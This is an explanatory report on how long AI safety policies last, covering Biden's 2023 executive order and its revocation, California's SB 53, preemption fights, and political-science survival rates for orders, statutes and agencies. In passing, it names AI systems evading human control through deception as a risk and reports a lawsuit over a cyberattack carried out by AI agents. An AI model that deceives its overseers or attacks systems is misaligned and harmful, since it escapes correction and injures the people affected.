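# How Long AI Safety Policies Last, and What That Shows About Advocates' Influence

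## What counts as a policy win, and when a win has lasted

AI safety policy is the set of laws, government orders, public bodies and company promises that aim to lower the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. These harms include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that escape their developers' control. Nearly all of this policy is recent. Between 2022 and 2026, people who worry about such harms won a presidential order, a round of company pledges, government testing institutes in Washington and London, and laws in the European Union and a few American states. Some of these measures were gone within two years, so it is hard to say how much influence those people had.

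On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a broad order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It lasted 448 days. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was fifty-ninth on the list.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, is much narrower. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, it applies only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those that also have over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The duties took effect on January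 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and they still apply in December 2026. So advocates got a broad measure that lasted only a short time and a narrow one that is still in force, and it isn't obvious which was the bigger success.

### Who wanted what

The term *AI safety advocates* covers the researchers, non-profits, funders and officials who press for policy against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the bill's sponsors as Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Labor groups, AI safety groups and the AI company Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology firms, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it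 unless it was amended.

The best-funded opponent in national politics is Leading the Future, an industry political committee. According to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, its aim is preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's bill on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). The companies disagree with one another, and some have changed position. OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

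Advocates in California first asked for much more than SB 53 contains. Its 2024 predecessor, SB 1047, would have set up a Board of Frontier Models and required third-party audits from 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Newsom vetoed it. As SB 53 moved through the legislature, amendments dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

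A *policy win* is a measure that advocates sought and that a government or company adopted, in whole or in part. The definition includes partial adoption because almost nothing on record would qualify otherwise. It leaves open the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the advocates. In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so some of what the law now compels would exist anyway.

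### Five kinds of measure, and who can undo them

An **executive order** is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and any later president can cancel it with a signature, without a vote or hearing. Cancelling the order does not automatically cancel what agencies did under it. Trump's January 2025 order directed two senior White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to rescind, replace or amend those actions "as appropriate", which left room for some to stay. Biden's order had also amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Trump's notice to Congress, *House Document 119-28*, confirmed that the emergency remained in effect.

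A **statute** is harder to remove. To repeal SB 53, both chambers of the California legislature would have to pass a new bill and the governor would have to sign it. The state Senate approved an earlier version of the law by 37 votes to 0. Defenders of existing law also tend to do better than people trying to change it. cainhillier's blog post *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* cites research by the political scientist Christine Mahoney in which 81% of American lobbyists defending the status quo reported some success, against 41% of those seeking change. The lobbyists rated their own success, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap is large. Advocates who get a statute passed then have the easier job of defending it.

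State statutes are also vulnerable because Congress can override them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its three-year preemption clause, which covers state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) judged that the clause could override three state laws on frontier developers. Advocates disagreed about the draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on the states. If Congress had passed it, advocates would have gained a federal statute and lost several state ones.

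Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI laws, and an earlier attempt failed. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that a coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, tried to add preemption to a must-pass defense bill in December 2025 but appeared unsuccessful. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. Trump's December 2025 order instead directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes a third tactic, direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) concludes that preemption will need votes from both parties.

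How well an **agency** holds up can depend on who created it. The US institute that tests frontier models is part of the Commerce Department and has no statute of its own, so the department's leadership can rename it or give it new work. The Great American AI Act would have written it into law. Even then, it would have depended on its yearly budget and on whoever the Commerce Secretary appointed to run it.

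An **international declaration** usually has no enforcement procedure, so nobody needs to repeal it. Governments can stop acting on it, or the next host can rename the meeting. Jess Whittlestone, a policy adviser at a British think tank, gives the standard example in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Britain held the "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, and its successor in Paris in early 2025 was called the "AI Action Summit". The US vice president, JD Vance, opened his remarks there by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety.

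A **company pledge** lasts as long as the company's management wants it to. The Biden White House negotiated nonbinding pledges in 2023, and The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* covers the second round. Trump negotiated the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control they promised: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as making industry self-regulation the official policy.

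SB 53 combines features of a statute and a pledge. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the law requires the company to follow it. A company can lawfully weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Surviving, shrinking and coming back

A measure has *formal survival* if its legal text, pledge or body still exists. SB 53 has formal survival because its provisions are still part of California's Business and Professions Code. A measure has *working survival* if it still serves its original purpose, whatever its name or legal status. The best example is the US institute's testing agreements with AI companies. They date from Biden's presidency, and Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release* reports that officials renegotiated them under Trump after the institute had changed its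 name. A *partial return* happens when a revoked or rejected measure comes back in another, often weaker, form. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine certain models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked.

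Working survival is the most useful of these ideas and the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide what a measure was for. The testing agreements survived if their purpose was to let government scientists see powerful models before the public does (*pre-release testing*). If the purpose was to make the results public, they never worked, because the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

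Measures can end or shrink in four ways.

- **Repeal.** Someone with the authority cancels the measure outright, as Trump did with Biden's order.
- **Amendment.** The measure keeps its name and loses some of its content. The cuts to SB 53 came before it became law, but they show how much can go this way: the bill's number never changed while its maximum penalty fell by nine-tenths.
- **Non-enforcement.** The text stays and nobody acts on it. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a passive one could leave it idle without any vote. A voluntary scheme can go the same way if companies decline to take part, a gap that the Congressional Research Service flags in the 2026 order.
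- **Change of purpose**, under the same name or a new one. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, toward AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack.

Outsiders can't easily tell when a law isn't being enforced. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first anonymized summary is due in January 2027. As of December 2026, anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but outsiders mostly have to trust that the incident reporting works.

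### Three ways to keep score

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure what the advocates achieved. A *peak score* is based on the strongest set of measures in force at any one time. A *current score* counts only the measures still working on the date of assessment. A *total-effect score* adds up each measure's strength over the time it worked, so a strong measure that lasted fifteen months might score the same as a weak one that lasts for years.

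Biden's order does well on the first score, gets at most some credit on the second for its partial return, and falls in between on the third. SB 53 is hard to rate on the third score because it is a *censored case*, meaning that it has not ended when the study stops, so its full lifetime is unknown. Counting only its first eleven months of operation would understate that lifetime, and assuming it will last for decades would be a guess.

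### Why a change of government is the usual test, and what else can end a measure

Politicians rarely repeal their own policies. Their successors don't share that attachment, and they take office on a date unrelated to how well any particular policy is working. A change of government is therefore a fairly clean test of whether a policy can survive without the people who made it, though it can also be a crude one. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 along with dozens of unrelated ones. In the opening section of the revocation order, he criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI, so the repeal is weak evidence that he had considered this particular policy and rejected it.

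SB 53 has not yet faced the equivalent test, a change of governor, because Newsom does not leave office until January 2027. Until then, comparing it with the defunct federal order makes the state law look more durable than it has proved to be.

Policy can also change a lot while the same people stay in power. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. Bullock traces the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. But Trump then postponed signing a broader version of his executive order on AI cyber threats, planned for May 21, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according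 to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). He signed a narrower version twelve days later. By August the companies had agreed to a voluntary review framework that the administration did not plan to publish, according to Fortune (2026).

Whittlestone lists elections, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international rivalry among the possible reasons governments lose interest. Technology can also weaken a measure. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations will cover a different set of models each year, and if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law could miss them without having been amended. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

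### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **July and September 2023:** Fifteen companies make nonbinding safety pledges to the White House.
- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit; the British and American governments announce AI safety institutes.
- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
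- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **February and June 2025:** Britain, then the United States, drops the word "safety" from its institute's name.
- **August 2025:** The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
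- **May and June 2026:** The US institute signs new testing agreements; Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **September 29, 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **November 2026:** California sues OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents.

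## How long government policies usually last

Biden's AI order lasted 448 days. Whether that is unusually short depends on how long executive orders normally last. Political scientists have studied this, and they have also counted how often federal agencies close and how often Congress rewrites its own laws. Their figures provide *base rates*, the usual outcomes for measures of a given kind.

The common claim that government programs never die rests partly on how people count. A well-known 1976 study by Herbert Kaufman, described in Lewis (2002), *The Politics of Agency Termination*, compared the agencies that existed in 1923 and in 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had closed. This method misses any agency that opened and closed between those years. Lewis instead listed the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. He gives this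 as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

### Counting measures that haven't ended yet

The other 175 agencies were still open when Lewis's data end, so they are censored cases, like SB 53. AI policy has many such cases, because almost all the surviving policies that advocates won are about three years old or younger. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, takes into account how long each censored case has lasted so far without treating that as its full lifespan.

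Suppose a researcher follows five imaginary measures and stops in December 2026.

| Measure | Years observed | Status when the study stops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | repealed |
| B | 1.5 | still in force |
| C | 2 | repealed |
| D | 3 | repealed |
| E | 4 | still in force |

Averaging only the three policies that ended gives two years, which is too low because it leaves out E, the longest-lived. Treating B and E as if they had ended on the last day raises the average to 2.3 years, which is still too low because neither had ended by then.

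The standard method moves forward through time and works out, at each repeal, what share of the measures still under observation got through it. When A ends after one year, four of the five get through. B leaves the count at a year and a half, because nobody has seen it any older than that. When C ends at two years, only C, D and E remain under observation, so two of three get through, and when D ends at three years, one of two does. Multiplying the shares gives 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 27 percent, as the chance that a measure of this kind lasts more than three years. The general formula is

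S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each n is the number of measures under observation just before a repeal, each d is the number that end at that moment, and the product covers every repeal up to time t. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier or product-limit estimate.

The *hazard rate* is the risk that a measure will end at a given age if it has lasted that long. The five measures were observed for a total of 11.5 years, and three were repealed, so the average hazard is about 26 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, measures would last 3.8 years on average, nearly twice the first estimate.

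Five cases are far too few for a forecast. If D had still been in force when the study ended, the three-year figure would double to 53 percent. The method also assumes that censored measures face the same risks as others of their age. That assumption could fail if, for example, legislators draft newer measures more carefully. Lewis also points out that some censored agencies may never close. He reran his analysis as if they had lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years, and the effects of agencies' fixed traits shrank but stayed statistically significant.

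### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, used survival analysis to study the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She tested whether an order's lifespan depended on features fixed at signing, such as whether a statute backed it, and on the political climate while it was in force. Because the climate changes over time, her data have a separate entry for each order in each year.

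According to Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* (2024), Thrower found that how long an executive order lasts depends on how closely the current president agrees with the one who signed it, the strength of its statutory authority, the political costs the signer faced, and whether the signer and Congress were aligned. Orders last longer when they come from periods of divided government, when the president's party doesn't control Congress. Thrower attributes this to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress, which gives later presidents less to object to. In a later blog post, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower also credits the orders' higher quality and the wider consensus behind them.

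Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* rechecked the data behind these results and found 20 missing revocations, plus 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. Correcting the errors left the results broadly similar. The bigger problem was that adding or dropping control variables could make most of the political effects positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The effect of disagreement between the signing president and a later one held up best. So the finding that presidents revoke opponents' orders is fairly solid, and the rest are tentative.

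Lowande and Poznansky therefore asked only whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. They covered nearly 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021, about 75 percent of which have never been revoked. The chance of revocation in the following term was 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the incoming president was from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the order had been signed under unified government.

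Counting only revocations misses smaller changes. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on how presidents alter earlier orders, reports that presidents changed half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, with some orders in more than one group. Most amendments were small, and fewer than 1 percent essentially rewrote an order. One likely reason is that when a president wants a big change, revoking the order takes less work than having the White House and agencies negotiate a new text.

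### When cancelling a policy doesn't undo it

Lowande and Poznansky's main contribution is to distinguish a policy from its outcomes. A policy states what the government should do from now on, so someone has to keep enforcing it, while an outcome has already happened. A new president can cancel a plan to build a border wall, but the miles already built will still be standing.

They classed an order as having "immutable" outcomes if it did one of three things:

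- released something the government can't get back, such as land or classified information
- physically moved or altered property
- assigned property or staff to a particular purpose

About 41 percent of orders had outcomes that were hard to reverse. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these and 30 percent of the others. The gap was still 6.6 points in a model of next-term revocation that accounts for political conditions. Party turnover seems to affect revocation mainly among orders whose outcomes are easy to reverse, though this difference between the two groups is statistically uncertain.

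A policy can have lasting effects even after it is revoked. In 2015 Barack Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers and some other surplus military gear from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but nothing changed in practice because police departments had already returned the equipment and the Defense Department had scrapped most of it. Michigan's old armored vehicles ended up as targets at a National Guard facility. Other orders are never carried out. On his second day in office, Obama ordered the prison at Guantánamo Bay closed within a year, but he never managed to close it. The Bush administration had not gathered the kind of evidence that courts require, and some of what it had came from coercive interrogation.

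Another problem with revocation data is that they include orders that had stopped having any effect long before anyone cancelled them. In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed one order that revoked more than 360 earlier ones, which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive". These made up about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data, and her main effects weaken when she leaves Reagan's order out. Some revocations are also partly for show. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Lowande said presidents often use unilateral action more to claim credit than to change policy.

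Most of Biden's AI order told agencies to write guidance, reports and rules, and Lowande and Poznansky code such instructions as easy to undo. The order is typical of its time. Most orders had hard-to-undo outcomes until the early 1950s, but only about one in five have had them since the Reagan administration, so 30 percent is probably a better guide to modern orders than the overall average.

A policy can also last because it creates its own defenders, which political scientists call *policy feedback*. Lowande and Poznansky use offshore drilling to distinguish feedback from immutable outcomes. Oil companies that have invested in a site will lobby to keep it open, which is feedback. The oil they have already pumped is an immutable outcome, because reversing the policy won't put it back in the ground.

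Foster uses a theory of feedback to explain why some orders last under later presidents who oppose them. The "Mexico City policy", which bars American funding for foreign groups that facilitate or advocate abortion, has switched on and off with the president's party since 1985. By contrast, the Obama administration decided not to enforce federal drug law against state-legal cannabis, and enforcement had not visibly resumed two years after Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the memos setting out that policy in January 2018. By then the states had a cannabis industry with money and political allies.

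Foster also argues that the usual comparison between orders and statutes is partly misleading. Interest groups strong enough to get a statute from Congress are also better able to defend it, while weaker groups settle for an order and later lose it because they are weak. If he is right, some of the gap in lifetimes between orders and statutes comes from the strength of their supporters rather than from legal form. Foster supports the argument with a formal model and one case, so the size of the effect is unknown. The argument complicates comparisons between Biden's order and the state AI laws, because advocates may have been stronger in Sacramento than in Washington.

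### What happens to policies that barely pass

None of these counts show what would have happened without the measure. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, estimated that using data on more than 800 state policies that voters decided in close referendums since 1900, according to his abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

Freitas-Groff uses a *regression discontinuity* design, comparing referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that wins 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5 percent in popularity, cost and backing, and small accidents such as the weather on polling day could have reversed the results. Only one of the two takes effect, so comparing many such pairs comes close to an experiment in which a coin toss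 decides which policies pass. *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, a study of voting in the US House, applies the same logic to close elections and treats the winning party as "quasi-randomly assigned".

Passing a measure raised the chance that it was in effect 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the measures that narrowly passed were in effect, as were just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Supporters of a failed measure often tried again and won, mostly within the first few decades. This matters a great deal for judging advocates' influence, because about half of the surviving measures that narrowly passed would probably exist even if they had lost the first vote. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047, and advocates got a weaker law a year later. Freitas-Groff found that failed proposals in Congress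 also often pass later in a weaker form, and he suspects that policies that are easier to bargain over persist less.

He thinks policies persist because interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then falls, so neither side reopens the question. Policies that had drawn much news coverage before the election season, or that directly affected many people, persisted less. The size of a policy's fiscal impact made no difference. He found no sign that policies persuade people or create their own supporters, which seems to conflict with Foster's account. Both could still be right, since Foster's case is a policy that helped create an industry, and few of the 800 state policies probably did that.

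### Statutes, programs and agencies

How long a federal law lasts without amendment seems to depend on who passed it. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied which significant federal laws Congress later amended. Laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified ones, which could entrench what they wanted. This is nearly the opposite of Thrower's result for executive orders. Both results may be true, because a president who compromises still writes one coherent text, while a divided Congress may pass a bundle of concessions that each side hopes to revise. Maltzman and Shipan also measured amendment, while Thrower measured revocation. If preemption in federal AI legislation needs votes from both parties, as Jung argues, the resulting law would be the kind that Congress tends to amend.

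*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) finds that federal programs are commonly restructured or terminated. It argues that the risk is greatest when the partisan makeup of Congress has moved far from that of the Congress that created the program. Political scientist Eric Patashnik gave the paper's numbers in an interview for the Niskanen Center: during its first ten years, a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of "mutating or dying". At that rate, 86 to 88 percent of programs get through three years intact, and 60 to 66 percent get through ten. After about a decade programs become harder to change, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, partly because interest groups and officials have built up around them by then.

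A law can stay on the books without working as intended. Lowande and Poznansky cite Patashnik's research for the point that opponents who can't repeal a law can still fight over its implementation and steer it away from its stated aim.

Lewis used a Cox model to estimate how political change affects the risk that an agency closes. The model estimates the factor by which a circumstance multiplies that risk, whatever the agency's age. An unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president when the agency opened, raises the risk by roughly two-thirds (the coefficient is 0.52, and e^0.52 is about 1.68). The risk is about twice as high when one party holds both the White House and Congress. Agencies that Congress created by statute are about half as likely to close as those that began by executive action. Agencies that opened under one party's full control and later came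 under the other's were about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years.

*Political Learning from Rare Events*, a theoretical study of agency closures, argues that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs. If so, the risk of closure should not fall steadily with age, and a new agency may be safer than one a few years old. The lack of closures among very young AI bodies would then be weak evidence that they are secure.

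Counts of agency closures depend on how closure is defined. Lewis counted an agency as closed only if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed together. A new name alone, or a move intact into a larger agency, did not qualify. By that rule, dropping the word "safety" from an AI institute's name would not count as a closure. Libgober (2020) calls such definitions the central difficulty in the debate about how long agencies last, since a looser test finds much more continuity than a strict legal one.

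### How far these rates apply to AI

In late 2024, these figures would have badly underestimated the risk to Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The usual risk of revocation in the next term was 11 percent, or perhaps 15 percent under a hostile successor. Those estimates were too low partly because the data mix a few contested orders with thousands of routine ones. Presidents may also have become more willing to revoke their predecessors' orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. In January 2025 Trump revoked 78 in a day. The comparison is rough because some of those were memoranda, but the old average is now probably much too low for a prominent order from the other party.

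The referendum results are a poor guide for a different reason. They depend on voters and politicians losing interest, and public interest in AI has grown since 2022. If Freitas-Groff is right about attention, dull provisions such as incident reporting should last longer than the famous parts of AI policy. His estimates of very long policy lifetimes also assume that the problem stays roughly the same. He suggests that changes in technology may make many policies useless before politicians repeal them, and gives transformative AI as a possible example. SB 53's computing threshold could become useless in this way.

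The ranking probably does apply to AI safety policies. Statutes outlast measures that rest on executive action, hostile successors raise the risk for every kind of policy, and new programs are vulnerable in their early years. These findings rest on large samples, some of them covering many changes of government. The percentages deserve much less trust, especially for company pledges, which none of these studies covered.

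There are also very few AI measures, and their fates are linked. Lowande and Poznansky warn that revocations are not independent events, since presidents often cancel many orders with one signature. Likewise, if Congress passed a broad preemption law, it could override the California, New York and Illinois statutes on the same day, and a survival analysis would count that one law as three separate endings.

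## The 2023 US executive order on AI and its revocation

Biden's Executive Order 14110 fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and most of it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Its eight aims included fair competition, support for workers, civil rights and privacy. AI safety advocates cared most about the first aim, making AI safe and secure, and the section on that aim contained the order's main duties on private companies.

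Most of the rest of the order gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines. The revocation did not itself undo the work they had finished, so the damage depended on how much each agency had done by January 20, 2025, and on what the new administration did with that work.

### What companies had to report

Biden's order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human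 control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

Companies had to report the training they were running or planning and how they protected it from attackers. They also had to report who held a model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that determine its output, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Finally, they had to report the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior. Until the government wrote testing guidance, this meant the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits or self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report, and these provisions gave officials no power to delay a release.

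It is hard to know what a model can do before training it, so Biden set an interim threshold based on computing power. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in about eleven and a half days. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the strongest public model at the time, at about a fifth of 10^26 operations, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. The Commerce Department could change the thresholds.

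The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information from companies. Republican critics argued that Congress never meant the law for this purpose. A second duty, on cloud computing companies, was based on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could aid cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to verify their customers' identities.

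### How far the reporting rules had got

The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024, using surveys under the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The bureau had not finalized it when Trump took office, so the reporting duty stopped after about a year in provisional form. The cloud rule, which the department proposed in January 2024, also stopped at the proposal stage.

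The timing was unlucky for the advocates, because the reporting duty ended just as it was starting to cover models that the public could use. The first models that outside analysts widely estimated to have passed 10^26 operations came out in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation. Companies also had to report planned training, so the government may have heard about some of these models in 2024, but outsiders can't check because the reports were confidential.

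Thrower found that orders with strong statutory authority last longer, but that authority did not protect the reporting requirement. The requirement was one of the few parts of the order backed by a specific statute, and it was also the part that Trump's allies most disliked. The revocation did not change the statute, so a later president could demand the same reports as long as Congress keeps renewing the law.

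### What Trump told agencies to review

On January 23, 2025, three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required his science adviser, his AI and crypto adviser and his national security adviser to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order. They had to identify any that conflicted with or might obstruct the new policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime.

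The reviewers had to judge whether an action got in the way of American dominance. Voluntary technical guidance could pass easily, because no company had to follow it. Trump ordered changes to only two documents by name, both memos on agencies' own use of AI. He did not require the reviewers to publish their conclusions, so it is hard to tell whether they approved a surviving document or never reviewed it.

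The day after the revocation, Frazier's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025) described it as reversing the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models. That was premature, because the government's testing institute, which had grown out of Biden's order, kept operating. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and its staff were informally reporting to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

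### The standards work and the smaller tasks

Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, 270 days to produce several guides. In July 2024 it published final versions of two. One applied its existing AI risk management framework to systems that generate text and images, and the other covered secure software development for such systems. Both stayed available after the revocation. They fit Lowande and Poznansky's idea of an outcome quite well, since companies had already downloaded them and could keep following them whatever the president thought.

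NIST did not finish its guidance on preventing misuse of dual-use models, which was the guidance closest to the advocates' concerns. It released a second draft in January 2025, days before Trump took office. In July 2025 the White House published the AI action plan that Order 14179 had called for. In it, officials told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its risk framework, which suggests they did not mean to scrap the framework.

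The smaller tasks had mixed results. The Treasury published a report on AI and cybersecurity risks in banking in March 2024, which later orders could not undo. The Department of Homeland Security set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, then ended all its advisory committee memberships in January 2025. For a third task, prompted by worries about engineered pandemics, Biden's White House wrote a framework under which federally funded scientists would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version.

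On the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House said agencies had completed more than 100 actions on schedule. The figure is a weak guide to the order's lasting effect, because an agency could complete an action just by proposing a rule or sending a report to another agency.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

Most of Biden's rules for agencies' own use of AI survived in new documents. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memo M-24-10. It required each major agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a list of its AI uses. Agencies had to test and monitor any use that could affect people's rights or safety, or end it. A second memo, M-24-18, covered buying AI systems.

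Trump gave the office 60 days to revise both memos. It released the replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, after 70 days, on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 kept the chief AI officers and the public lists, and merged the rights and safety categories into one called "high-impact AI". Agencies still had to test such systems before using them, assess their effects and keep a human responsible. The memo dropped most of its predecessor's language on discrimination and equity, and put more weight on adopting AI quickly.

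Congress had already required guidance on how federal agencies use AI in laws from 2020 and 2022, and Biden's order added detail to that requirement. Trump's budget office therefore needed some version of the guidance, and editing the old text was easier than starting again. No law, however, required the Commerce Department to collect reports on large training runs. The agency-use rules survived, but they mattered mainly to civil rights groups and people who work on how government runs, and they do little about engineered pandemics or systems that escape control.

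### Mythos and the order Trump nearly didn't sign

For over a year the Trump administration showed little interest in bringing back federal oversight of frontier models, until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the White House scrambled in the following days to set up a task force across several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure from cyberattack still had no access to the model.

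Officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government access to models for 90 days before release, TechTarget reported. Trump rejected it hours before the signing planned for May 21, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reportedly after David Sacks objected. Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 in private on June 2.

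The LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who said the signed order was almost the same as a leaked draft. The one major change he saw was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Ball called this a small concession, while Sacks called it a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The post also favors 30 days, since 90 is longer than a whole product cycle. A shorter review is easier for companies to accept but gives testers less time to find problems.

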